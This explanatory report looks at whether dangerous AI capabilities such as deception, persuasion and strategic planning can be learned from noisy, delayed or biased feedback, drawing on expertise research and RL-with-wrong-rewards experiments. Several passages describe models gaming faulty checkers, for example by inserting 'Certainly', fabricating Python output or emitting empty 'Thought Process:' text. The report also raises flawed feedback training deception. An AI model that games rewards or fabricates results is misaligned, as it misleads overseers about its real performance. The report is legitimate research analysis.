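# Which dangerous AI capabilities can be learned from poor feedback

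## When experience produces skill and when it does not

People get better at some tasks with practice but stay mediocre at others however long they practise. Psychologists trace much of the difference to feedback, meaning information about how a judgement or action turned out. A tennis player sees at once where the ball landed, but a manager who turns down a job applicant almost never finds out how that applicant would have done. The psychologist Robin Hogarth named these two situations in *Educating Intuition* (2001). In a kind learning environment, feedback is prompt, accurate and representative of the cases in which the person will later use the skill. In a wicked one, it is missing, late, noisy or misleading, so a person can draw the wrong lesson from experience.

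The distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers also train AI systems on feedback, and several abilities that would make a system dangerous seem to belong to wicked environments. Four of them are deception, persuasion, strategic planning and research taste, the ability to judge which research questions and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in. One view is that poor feedback limits machines as it limits people, so AI could far outdo humans at mathematics and programming and still be ordinary at these four. Another view is that AI can overcome poor feedback by means that people lack, such as vastly more practice. A more worrying possibility is that flawed feedback trains systems to deceive, because a system can earn reward by looking right even when it is wrong.

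### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitive judgements went wrong, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements were often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out when intuitive judgements are good and when they go wrong, and were surprised to find that they agreed about most of it.

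Kahneman and Klein start from a definition of intuition by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of research on chess expertise. In Simon's account, a cue in the situation brings to mind stored information that supplies the answer. A chess master spots a good move at a glance in much the same way that a child recognises a dog. Kahneman and Klein argue that this kind of skill requires an environment with valid cues and enough opportunity to learn them, which means long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. By validity they mean how closely the cues a person can observe are related to the outcome.

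Fire commanders meet both conditions. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders usually came up with a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it only if they saw a flaw. The researchers had expected them to choose between two options at a time. Commanders could work this way because there are usually warning signs before a burning building collapses, and because they could draw on more than a decade of real and imagined fires. Similarly, some nurses in neonatal intensive care could identify infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and listed the signs they had used. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

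A stock picker gets plenty of practice and sees prices all day, but has no reliable cues to learn from. If public information could predict that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting has the same problem. They infer this because the experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers, which suggests that the difficulty is probably in the task.

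This second inference is weaker than the one about shares. Experts may fail because there are no cues or because they have overlooked the cues that exist, and the record of failure looks the same either way. In baseball, experts neglected better cues that were available to them. Kahneman and Klein themselves point out that scouts had ample opportunity to learn and still gave too much weight to a player's appearance. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that professional clubs overvalued speed relative to hitting patience and power until statistical analysis of the game spread.

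Validity also depends on the exact task. Larrick and Feiler note that an analyst can value a company's stock fairly well from its earnings and the going price-to-earnings ratio, while changes in the stock's price are close to a random walk. They find the same split in American football. Professional teams' scouts can tell which college players are likely to do well, and would easily beat novices at it, but no team is reliably better than the others because all of them have invested in the same skill. In competitive fields, then, "unpredictable" often means unpredictable for anyone who knows only what their rivals know.

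Experience can produce skill even when outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity game despite the large role of chance, because the signs of a favourable bet are stable and a player can learn them. A good player loses many hands but comes out ahead over thousands. Irreducible error consists of the mistakes that even the best use of the available information cannot prevent, and a game can have a lot of it and still leave a wide gap between strong and weak players. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same class as poker, though only in passing. If they are right, the uncertainty of war is not by itself a reason to think that strategic skill has a low ceiling.

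People cannot tell by introspection whether they have a skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school then showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt certain about each new candidate, and he named this the illusion of validity.

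### The doctor who was always right

Hogarth illustrated wicked environments with a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever in its first stages. He believed the disease showed in the tongue, so he felt patients' tongues and then announced which of them would fall ill. His predictions were always correct, but he did not wash his hands, and Thomas concluded that he was spreading the disease himself.

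The doctor's feedback was quick, clear and plentiful, but it was worthless because his examinations caused the outcomes he used to judge himself. Seeing another thousand patients would have made him more confident without making him more skilled.

*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) turns the idea into a test by checking whether the information in the setting where a person learns matches the information in the setting where they apply what they learned. For example, a personnel manager who hires on the basis of a test score sees how the high scorers perform but never sees how the low scorers would have performed, because they did not get the job. The new recruits may also get excellent mentors, which raises their performance and makes the test look better than it is. Or the local university may lower its admission standards, so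 that the strongest candidates disappear from the pool while the manager keeps hiring the same way. In each case, the manager's experience is a poor sample of what they need to know.

By this test, random error does not make an environment wicked. If scores predict performance only loosely, but the deviations from the trend are pure chance, Hogarth and colleagues still class the environment as kind. They concede that predictions can be worse in a very noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones. Their distinction depends on the cause of the mismatch, which matters in practice because chance errors tend to average out over a large sample, whereas systematic errors may persist however many cases the learner sees. Hogarth's earlier definition was broader and included any poor, misleading or missing feedback. The broader definition is more useful for judging whether a learner will struggle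 at all, and the narrower one for judging whether more data would help.

### Which professions have real experts

By the early 1990s two groups of researchers had reached opposite verdicts on experts. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in Experts*, argued that they had been looking at different people. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found their judgement flawed. Cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in static subjects, such as physics, and found them impressive. Shanteau's review of the professions, as Kahneman and Klein report it, came out like this:

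| What the studies found | Professions |
|---|---|
| Real expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance despite experience | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
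| Expertise in some activities and not in others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau looked for what set the successful professions apart, and his list included predictable outcomes, ample experience, good feedback, and objects that stay the same while the expert examines them. These advantages tend to occur together, so we cannot tell from the lists of professions which of them produce skill. Most of the professions in the middle row have to judge or predict what people will do. This bears on AI because deceiving, persuading and planning against an opponent require the same ability.

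Kahneman and Klein call the mixed cases "fractionated expertise" and think they are the norm. An auditor may be expert with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters do better with temperature and rain than with hail. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart, Roebber and Bosart, 1997) analysed forecasts of temperature and precipitation and found much greater differences between tasks than between forecasters. *Expertise of Court Judges* (Shanteau and Dalgleish, 2010) concludes that expertise has to be assessed task by task. The same caution applies to machines, since "persuasion", for example, covers both closing a sale and changing someone's politics, and a system could be excellent at one and poor at the other.

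Fractionation also helps to explain overconfidence. Kahneman suggests that finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, much of it encouraging, and then carry that confidence over to long-term judgements, where feedback on their failures is late, sparse and ambiguous.

### Five faults of feedback

"Wicked" covers at least five separate faults, and a learner that copes well with one of them may do badly with another.

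Noisy feedback is right on average but often wrong in a single case, as when a poker player bets well and loses. Delayed feedback arrives long after the action, when other events may also have affected the outcome. Larrick and Feiler give the example of emergency-room doctors, who see the immediate result of a treatment but seldom the long-term one. Even if they learned the long-term result, other doctors' treatments and the patient's own behaviour would make it hard to tell what their treatment had contributed. Working out which of many earlier actions caused a late outcome is called the credit assignment problem.

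Biased feedback is wrong in a consistent direction, so more of it does not correct the error. The typhoid doctor is the extreme case, and a more ordinary one is a shopkeeper deciding how much stock to order. If some is left unsold, the shopkeeper knows exactly how far the order exceeded demand, but if it sells out, the shopkeeper knows only that demand was higher than the order, not by how much. Larrick and Feiler describe research in which people in this position came to underestimate demand, even after training in supply management and with incentives to be accurate.

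There can also be too few cases to learn from. People often get only one attempt at a big decision, compared with hundreds at the same jump in a video game. They sometimes make the shortage worse. For example, a manager who gets a bad first result from a new process may never try it again, and so never learn whether the result was a fluke. Lastly, the rules may change after someone has learned them, as they did for the manager whose applicant pool got weaker. But Hogarth and colleagues point out that people can learn a regular pattern of change, such as the seasons, from experience.

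Low validity is a problem with the task rather than the feedback, and Larrick and Feiler treat the two as separate limits on expertise. Someone guessing coin tosses gets perfect feedback but has nothing to learn. A doctor may never hear how a patient fared, even if the disease is highly predictable. Weather forecasters have reliable cues and learn within a day whether it rained. In one well-known study, it rained on 90 per cent of the occasions when they had put the chance at 90 per cent. On many other kinds of question, people who say they are 90 per cent sure are right about 70 per cent of the time.

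Popular writing tends to run all of this together. The blog post *Kind and Wicked* (2024), for instance, describes wicked environments as having unclear rules as well as delayed or uncertain feedback, and places them in complex systems that involve people. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay from a business publication, objects that this mixes up two properties. A domain is ill-structured when its concepts take such different forms from case to case that general rules are of limited use. Business is like that and arithmetic is not. Whether a learner gets good feedback is another matter, since someone can practise a well-structured craft and never see the results, or work in a messy field and keep careful track of every decision. (Policy researchers add to the confusion with "wicked problems", which for Kawa, Arceño and colleagues (2021), in *Training Wicked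 Scientists for a World of Wicked Problems*, are problems such as climate change, where the people involved disagree about the nature and cause of the trouble.)

The objection is a good one. If wickedness lies in how someone learns and not in the subject itself, people can sometimes remove it. Commoncog recommends recording decisions when making them and following up old cases, as many investors do. Developers who control an AI system's training can change its feedback more extensively than this, but they cannot add cues to a task that has none.

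### The four capabilities and the word "superhuman"

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief because that belief serves the deceiver's ends, so honest mistakes don't count. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, whether the claims are true or false, so it overlaps with deception. Strategic planning means choosing a course of action that spans months or years, and revising it as events unfold and other people react. Research taste, as above, is about picking questions and experiments before anyone knows the results.

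Deception, persuasion, long-term planning and scientific research each have a different problem with feedback. Liars know when they have been caught, but may never learn who stopped believing them without saying so. Persuaders hear people's replies but rarely see how they later vote or what they buy. Planners may get only one chance to try a long plan. Scientists see the results of the projects they chose but almost never those of the projects they passed over, just as hiring managers rarely learn how rejected candidates would have performed.

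"Superhuman" can mean better than the average person, better than the best expert, or better than a team of experts with their usual tools. Used alone below, it means better than the best human experts at the same task. The gaps between these standards depend on the field. A chess champion is much better than the average person, but if Kahneman and Klein are right, the leading expert in long-range political forecasting is hardly better, so a system that beat that expert would not have shown much. Reputation is also a bad way to identify the best expert. Burgman, McBride and colleagues asked experts to predict how they and their peers would do on sets of questions, and the experts' views of one another were consistent but a poor guide to actual performance. For catastrophic risk, the most relevant comparison is often the team with tools, because governments and companies rely on such teams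 to defend themselves.

A language model first learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it then attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of output that earned more reward more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer (a verifiable reward), or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human judgements.

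## What noise, delay and bias each do to a learner

Noise, delay and bias harm a learner in different ways, and we can calculate how much with simple arithmetic. Researchers have also measured some of these effects by training language models on rewards that were deliberately wrong or that came only at the end of a long task.

### Noise and the number of cases

Suppose a doctor has two treatments for the same illness. One works 55 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but the doctor does not know which is which. A single patient's recovery says almost nothing about it. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of patients the doctor must try on each treatment is

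n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With the 1.96, a doctor comparing two equally good treatments would wrongly see a difference 5 per cent of the time. With the 0.84, the doctor has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real difference. The square brackets contain the random variation in outcomes, and the last term is the square of the gap between the treatments. For 55 and 50 per cent, n is about 1,560 patients on each treatment. A doctor who sees one such patient a week would need 60 years, while a computer system running 100,000 cases a day would need 45 minutes. Halving the gap to 2.5 points quadruples the number of cases, because the formula squares the gap.

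This doctor at least sees correctly whether each patient recovered. Now suppose that someone keeps careless records, so that each result has a probability ρ of going down as its opposite. A treatment that truly works with probability p then appears to work with probability

p(1 − ρ) + (1 − p)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p

The first ρ is the same for both treatments, so it cancels when the doctor compares them. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2ρ), so the number of cases needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ρ)².

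| Share of results flipped (ρ) | Fraction of the gap that remains | Data needed, relative to accurate records |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |
| 50% | 0 | No amount is enough |

When 40 per cent of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the doctor needs about 39,000 patients on each treatment, or 1,500 years of weekly appointments. The computer system needs about 19 hours. Above 50 per cent, the recorded gap between the treatments changes sign, and a diligent learner comes to prefer the worse one. If false positives (failures recorded as successes) and false negatives (successes recorded as failures) have different rates, the true gap is multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two rates, a number statisticians call Youden's index, or J.

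The table assumes that success and failure are both common. Noise does more damage when successes are rare, because false successes then outnumber real ones. With accurate records, telling a 2 per cent success rate from a 1 per cent rate takes about 2,300 cases of each. If 10 per cent of the results are flipped, it takes about 24,000, roughly ten times as many rather than the 1.6 times given in the table.

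### Outcomes that nobody can predict

Once the doctor has seen enough cases, they know which treatment is better, but that treatment still fails 45 per cent of the time. Noise in the feedback and unpredictability in the outcome both slow learning. More data can make up for the noise, but unpredictability also limits how accurate anyone's predictions can become.

Psychologists separate the learner's shortcomings from the limits of the task with the lens model. The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a judge who cannot see an outcome directly and has to infer it through a "lens" of imperfect cues. In 1964 Ledyard Tucker put the idea into an equation:

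rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Take an admissions officer who predicts students' university marks from test scores, school grades and references.

- rₐ is achievement, the correlation between the officer's predictions and the actual marks.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the environment, or how closely the best weighted sum of the cues tracks the marks. It is a measure of validity.
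- Rₛ is the officer's consistency, or how closely a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the officer's own predictions. It falls if the officer rates identical applications differently on different days.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. It is high if the officer gives each cue about the weight it deserves.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave out. It is positive if the officer notices something real that the sums miss, such as a telling combination of cues.

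If Rₑ is 0.6, G and Rₛ are both 0.8 and C is zero, achievement is about 0.38. Good feedback could raise G and Rₛ to 1, which would raise achievement to 0.6. Following up more students would not raise it further unless the officer found new cues or new ways of combining the old ones.

The ceiling therefore depends on which cues the researcher wrote down. A low Rₑ shows that a weighted sum of those cues predicts poorly, but the outcome may still be predictable by other means. Baseball scouts, for example, overlooked better statistics. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* pooled 29 studies, with 1,032 people and 43 judgement tasks, and found an average achievement of 0.42. The average was 0.22 in psychology and 0.58 in a group of other professions. Achievement alone doesn't show how much better a judge could do, since 0.42 could be close to the limit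 of one task and half the limit of another.

### Delay and chains of lessons

Suppose a company has to learn ten lessons about a market. Each takes a year to show its result, and each depends on the one before, because the company cannot design its second product until it knows why customers did or did not buy the first. If a lesson takes n trials and the company can run m trials a day, the total time is

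10 × (1 year + n/m days)

At 100,000 trials a day, the 3,120 trials of the medical example take ten years and seven and a half hours. More computing power can remove only the seven and a half hours.

A learner could get round this by trying every possible sequence of choices side by side, but the number of sequences doubles with each yes-or-no lesson. Ten lessons make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sequences, and twenty make more than a million. The learner would need only as long as one sequence takes to play out, which might be a single year if the choices do not have to be a year apart. But it would have to list every option before seeing any results, and would need a separate copy of the situation for each sequence. That is possible in a simulation but not in a real war, which a government cannot restart from the same point.

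Delay also makes learning harder because other actions pile up between an action and its result. Suppose an outcome depends on T decisions whose effects add up, and each contributes a similar amount of random variation. The variance that hides the effect of any one decision then grows in proportion to T, and by the sample-size formula, so does the number of cases needed to detect that effect. Judging one of a hundred decisions would take about a hundred times as many cases as judging a single decision made alone. This is the mildest form of the credit assignment problem, which gets harder if the value of one decision depends on the others.

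### Why more data does not cure bias

In the example of the two treatments, the worse one might give patients a brief lift, so that 60 per cent report a recovery when only 50 per cent have recovered. Reports for the better treatment are accurate, at 55 per cent. The doctor would then have about a 76 per cent chance of seeing the worse treatment ahead after 100 patients on each, and a 99.8 per cent chance after 1,560 on each.

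The expected squared error of an estimate from n cases is b² + σ²/n, where b is the bias and σ² is the variance of a single case. More data reduces the variance term but not the bias. Flipped results, where a success is recorded as a failure or the reverse, are only noise if they are equally likely whatever action the learner chooses. If the flips favour one kind of action, the same number of them produces a bias.

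Bias is worse for a learner that chooses its own actions, as in RL. The learner drifts towards cases where the feedback is too generous, so a growing share of the feedback it receives is wrong.

### Training language models on wrong rewards

Researchers can test this arithmetic by taking maths or programming problems with a reliable checker, corrupting the rewards during training, and grading the trained model with the reliable checker. Most use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same problem, the checker scores each one, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

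Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors should do to GRPO. If p is the probability of a bad answer, it changes over time at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. The sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, bad answers die out, and if it is negative, they take over. At zero the model drifts. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python code with different amounts of noise, and its accuracy on new problems switched from rising to falling at J = 0, as they had predicted. They conclude that noise affects the rate of learning but not its fate.

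In this theory, the speed of learning is multiplied by roughly J, so 40 per cent flips make learning about five times slower, not 25. Rad and colleagues follow the average direction of training and ignore random wandering around it, whereas the larger figure measures how much more feedback is needed to be confident about one small difference. Their formula also implies that a model that never gives a right answer (p = 1) does not change at any noise level, because there is no success to reinforce.

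The most striking evidence that a learner can tolerate noise comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards for a random 40 per cent of them. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent with accurate rewards. When they reversed the rewards for half the problems, training collapsed. In another run, they rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking the answers. The score still peaked at 70.21 per cent, but the model then began reasoning at such length that it ran out of space to answer.

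The second run suggests that so much noise did little harm because the model had probably picked up most of the necessary skill while learning to predict text, and the rewards mainly brought it out. Lv and colleagues share this view, and they found that Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker reasoner, tolerated noise poorly. The small effect of noise in the second run is therefore weaker evidence about skills a model does not already have.

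Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar pattern in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. With accurate rewards, the model scored 0.890 out of 1. Its score stayed within 0.01 of that at noise rates up to 20 per cent and within about 0.02 at 30 per cent, then dropped substantially at 40 per cent. With so few test problems and training runs, the true drop at 20 per cent could be nearly 0.03.

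The two teams disagree about which random errors matter most. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards of all the answers to a question together, and argued that reversing them one at a time would hardly count as noise. Plesner and colleagues tried both at a rate of 10 per cent and found that single reversals did more harm. Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.900 with accurate rewards, 0.891 with group reversals and 0.864 with single reversals. Reversing a whole group reverses every comparison within it, so if a share ρ of groups is reversed, the average signal is (1 − 2ρ) times the clean one. A single reversal also shifts the group average that GRPO uses to judge the other answers. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

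Other results make noise look implausibly harmless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave rewards at random, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. They attribute the gain to a quirk of GRPO that amplifies habits the model already has, in this case working through problems in code. Llama3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests instead that Qwen had seen the test problems before, and reports that on a fresh benchmark only correct rewards gave consistent gains. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, and Llama3.1-8B only 3.8 per cent. Researchers still dispute the mechanism. General claims about noise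 tolerance need caution because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

The strongest disagreement comes from Zhu and Kang (2026), *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They re-examined a set of supposedly wrong answer keys from earlier work and found that 16.4 per cent of the answers were right. After they removed these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8 to 10 per cent lower when trained only on wrong keys than when trained on correct ones. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 per cent when a tenth were wrong to 9.8 per cent when all were. They also corrected 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries, 372 of which contained human errors. Training on the uncorrected version gave 5 to 12 per cent lower accuracy than training on the corrected one.

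Gupta and Joshi think most of this conflict comes from using one word for different errors. Lv and colleagues flipped rewards at random. Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that a Qwen model had itself produced as the answer key, so training rewarded the model for repeating its own mistakes, and they found that it earned much more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones. That is closer to bias than to noise, as this report uses the terms. The same confusion can make models look more tolerant of errors than they are. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models coped with 70 per cent corrupted labels in maths and science. That would be impossible if 70 per cent of rewards were flipped, but a wrong answer key mostly gives every answer to that question a zero, and the model can still learn from the other questions. On graph problems, both Qwen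 and Llama got worse at 50 per cent.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared noise with bias in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific faults into the checker that graded the models' answers. Random errors mostly just delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a common format also mostly just delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.

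Wrongly accepting bad answers was more serious. In one version, the checker approved any response that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word but still did the arithmetic, and it stopped improving once nearly everything it wrote earned full reward. In another version, the checker approved any response that contained "python", and the model started writing code that it could not run and making up the output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6 per cent with a sound checker, 64.3 per cent with "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent with "python".

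The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the checker made very few mistakes at the start, and in one pair of tests the checker with strictly more errors did less damage. The drop depended on how often the model used the trigger at first and how much extra reward the trigger brought. When the "python" fault worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

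Faults that developers did not plant can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language model acted as the judge and had a weakness for the opening words of an explanation. By the end, 94 per cent of the trained model's responses consisted of "Thought Process:". But not every generous checker does such damage. Incomplete unit tests in another study raised the training reward by 8.37 points without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. (Training on human approval raises the same problem, since people also have weaknesses that a model can find.)

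Developers can correct for random errors if they know how common they are. Subtracting the false-positive rate from each reward and dividing by J makes the reward right on average, but the division also magnifies random variation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the error rates first and reports gains of up to 6.7 percentage points in maths and 1.5 in coding. Gupta and Joshi note that a related correction failed on wrong answer keys drawn from the model's own errors, even with the true error rates, and that nobody had tested either correction against a fault that a model can exploit. Egashira and colleagues had more success with occasional accurate feedback. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step meant that training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required a perfect checker on every second step.

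### Rewards that come at the end of a long task

In these experiments the reward came soon after a fairly short answer. Agents that browse the web or repair software work for much longer before they get any feedback on whether they succeeded. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts a simple maths solution at about 500 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) and says a hard one can take 30,000 or more. An agent's task often takes 10 to 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so if one bad command on the third turn makes the attempt fail, dozens of sensible commands after it get the same penalty.

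Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how much more training a model needs as proofs get longer. They built logic puzzles in which they could set the depth of the proof, meaning its number of steps. The model read a list of facts, chose which of several statements followed from them, and earned a reward only for the final choice. The number of training steps it needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy grew as a power of the proof's depth. With simple "if-then" rules, the exponent was 1.05, so a proof ten times as deep took about 11 times as much training. When the puzzles also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all", the exponent was 2.60, so a proof ten times as deep took about 400 times as much.

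Deeper proofs made learning much harder but not impossible, since the difficulty did not grow exponentially over the range tested. Starting with easier puzzles reduced it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a later reward from that of a harder problem, because deeper proofs involve both. It also measures delay in reasoning steps that take a computer moments, so the result does not carry over to delays of months.

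*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found a similar problem on more realistic tasks when it trained web agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 actions per task. The 20-action agents learned more slowly at first because it was harder to tell which actions had mattered. They began to recover after several rounds, and eventually outperformed the other agents on complex sites that required exploration. Developers can also use fewer long examples, which are expensive to produce. In a small test on multiplication, *h1* (2025) found that training mostly on short problems could match training on an even mix of lengths, as long as the model got more computation.

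### Working out which action mattered

Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language models between January 2024 and July 2026. Some restart the model from a point in the middle of an attempt and let it finish many times. If it succeeds 60 per cent of the time when restarted just before a step and 20 per cent when restarted just after it, the step was probably a mistake. Others use game theory's Shapley value, which credits each action with its average contribution across the possible combinations of actions. Hindsight methods start from the result and trace which parts of the attempt led to it. *HISR* (2026), for example, divides a task into segments that match its sub-goals and gives more weight to the segments that look important in retrospect.

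Another approach is to train a second model, called a process reward model, to score every step so that the learner gets feedback before the end. This can replace delay with bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that step-by-step rewards are easier to exploit if developers specify them badly, and *Stop Summation* (2025) gives examples. When the scoring model gave higher scores to steps that looked like thinking, the trained model produced thoughts and never solved the problem. Adding a check of the final answer helped, but when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores, training collapsed at step 365 even with that check.

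A learner can judge an action more reliably by trying alternatives from the same point, but it has to be able to return to that point. Zhang shows that a written record is not always enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. For example, a negotiator might make concessions only when the other side is secretly in a hurry, and close every deal. That record is equally consistent with concessions helping or doing harm, and more deals of the same kind would not settle the question. A developer can restore a saved copy of a software project and try a different command, but nobody can do this with a real negotiation. For real tasks that can't be restored, better credit assignment methods may have to rely on guesses about what would have happened.

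### How much a single reward can convey

Some researchers think RL on long tasks is also inherently inefficient. When a model learns to predict text, it can learn from every token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that in RL the model may have to write thousands or even millions of tokens to get a single bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

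An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast splits the problem into two parts:

bits per unit of computation = attempts per unit of computation × bits per attempt

Longer tasks give a learner fewer results in a given time. Each result also often carries less than one bit of information, because a predictable result is not very informative. If a model succeeds half the time, each result carries a full bit, but if it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, a result carries only 0.08 bits on average. Noise reduces the amount further. When 40 per cent of the rewards are flipped, a result can carry at most 0.03 bits. A hard task with a late and unreliable reward combines all these losses.

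*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that generating attempts takes much more computation than reading text. But RL works, as the title implies, so the amount of information cannot be all that matters. Much of what a model learns from ordinary text is trivia, while a reward depends directly on whether the model did the task. If RL mostly strengthens skills that the model already has, a few bits of reward may be enough to select the right ones.

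The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to compare RL training with letting a model think for longer. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking typically takes 10,000 times as much RL training. Ord expects such increases to become impractical soon, but his forecast is based on a few models and the methods used to train them. Better credit assignment or better-chosen tasks could change the ratio. Training data may also be scarcer than computation. A company that wanted to train a system on the results of real five-year business plans would run out of finished plans long before it ran out of processors.

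## The case that poor feedback caps what AI can do

The case for a ceiling combines two claims. The first is that some tasks have so much irreducible error that even a perfect learner could learn little. The second is that AI cannot get the feedback it needs to learn what can be learned. This second limit would apply only to systems whose developers could find no better source of feedback.

### Two predictions about forecasting and persuasion

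The best-known version of this case is in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing. But they think machines will far outperform people at only a few real-world tasks. Machines do so at chess because it rewards fast calculation, and people calculate slowly. In many other tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, much of the error is irreducible and people already perform close to the limit.

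They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

The condition about self-interest rules out much of the usual evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a set of tests called *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of these, researchers only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. In others, the AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. We can't learn much from either result about whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

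High irreducible error is not enough to support these predictions, as the poker example showed. The argument also depends on the claim that trained people have already learned nearly everything there is to learn.

### How much accuracy do experts miss?

That claim is often false for individual experts. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did at least as well in almost all of them.

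Lewis Goldberg went further in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' judgements correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas' predictions correlated 0.31. A formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46.

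A formula that copies a judge can outperform the judge because it always gives the same answer for the same scores. In the lens model equation, the formula has perfect consistency, so its achievement is G × Rₑ. The admissions officer in the earlier example had an achievement of about 0.38, but a formula copying that officer would reach 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The officer could beat the formula only by picking up enough useful information that the formula leaves out, which here means a C above 0.2.

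*Determinants of Linear Judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) pooled results from 249 judgement tasks in 86 articles. On average, people's judgements had a correlation of about 0.56 with the true values, and formulas that copied the judges tended to be more accurate than the judges themselves. But people used the cues about as well in noisy environments as in predictable ones. This suggests that they do worse at noisy tasks largely because of the noise itself, which gives the sceptics some support.

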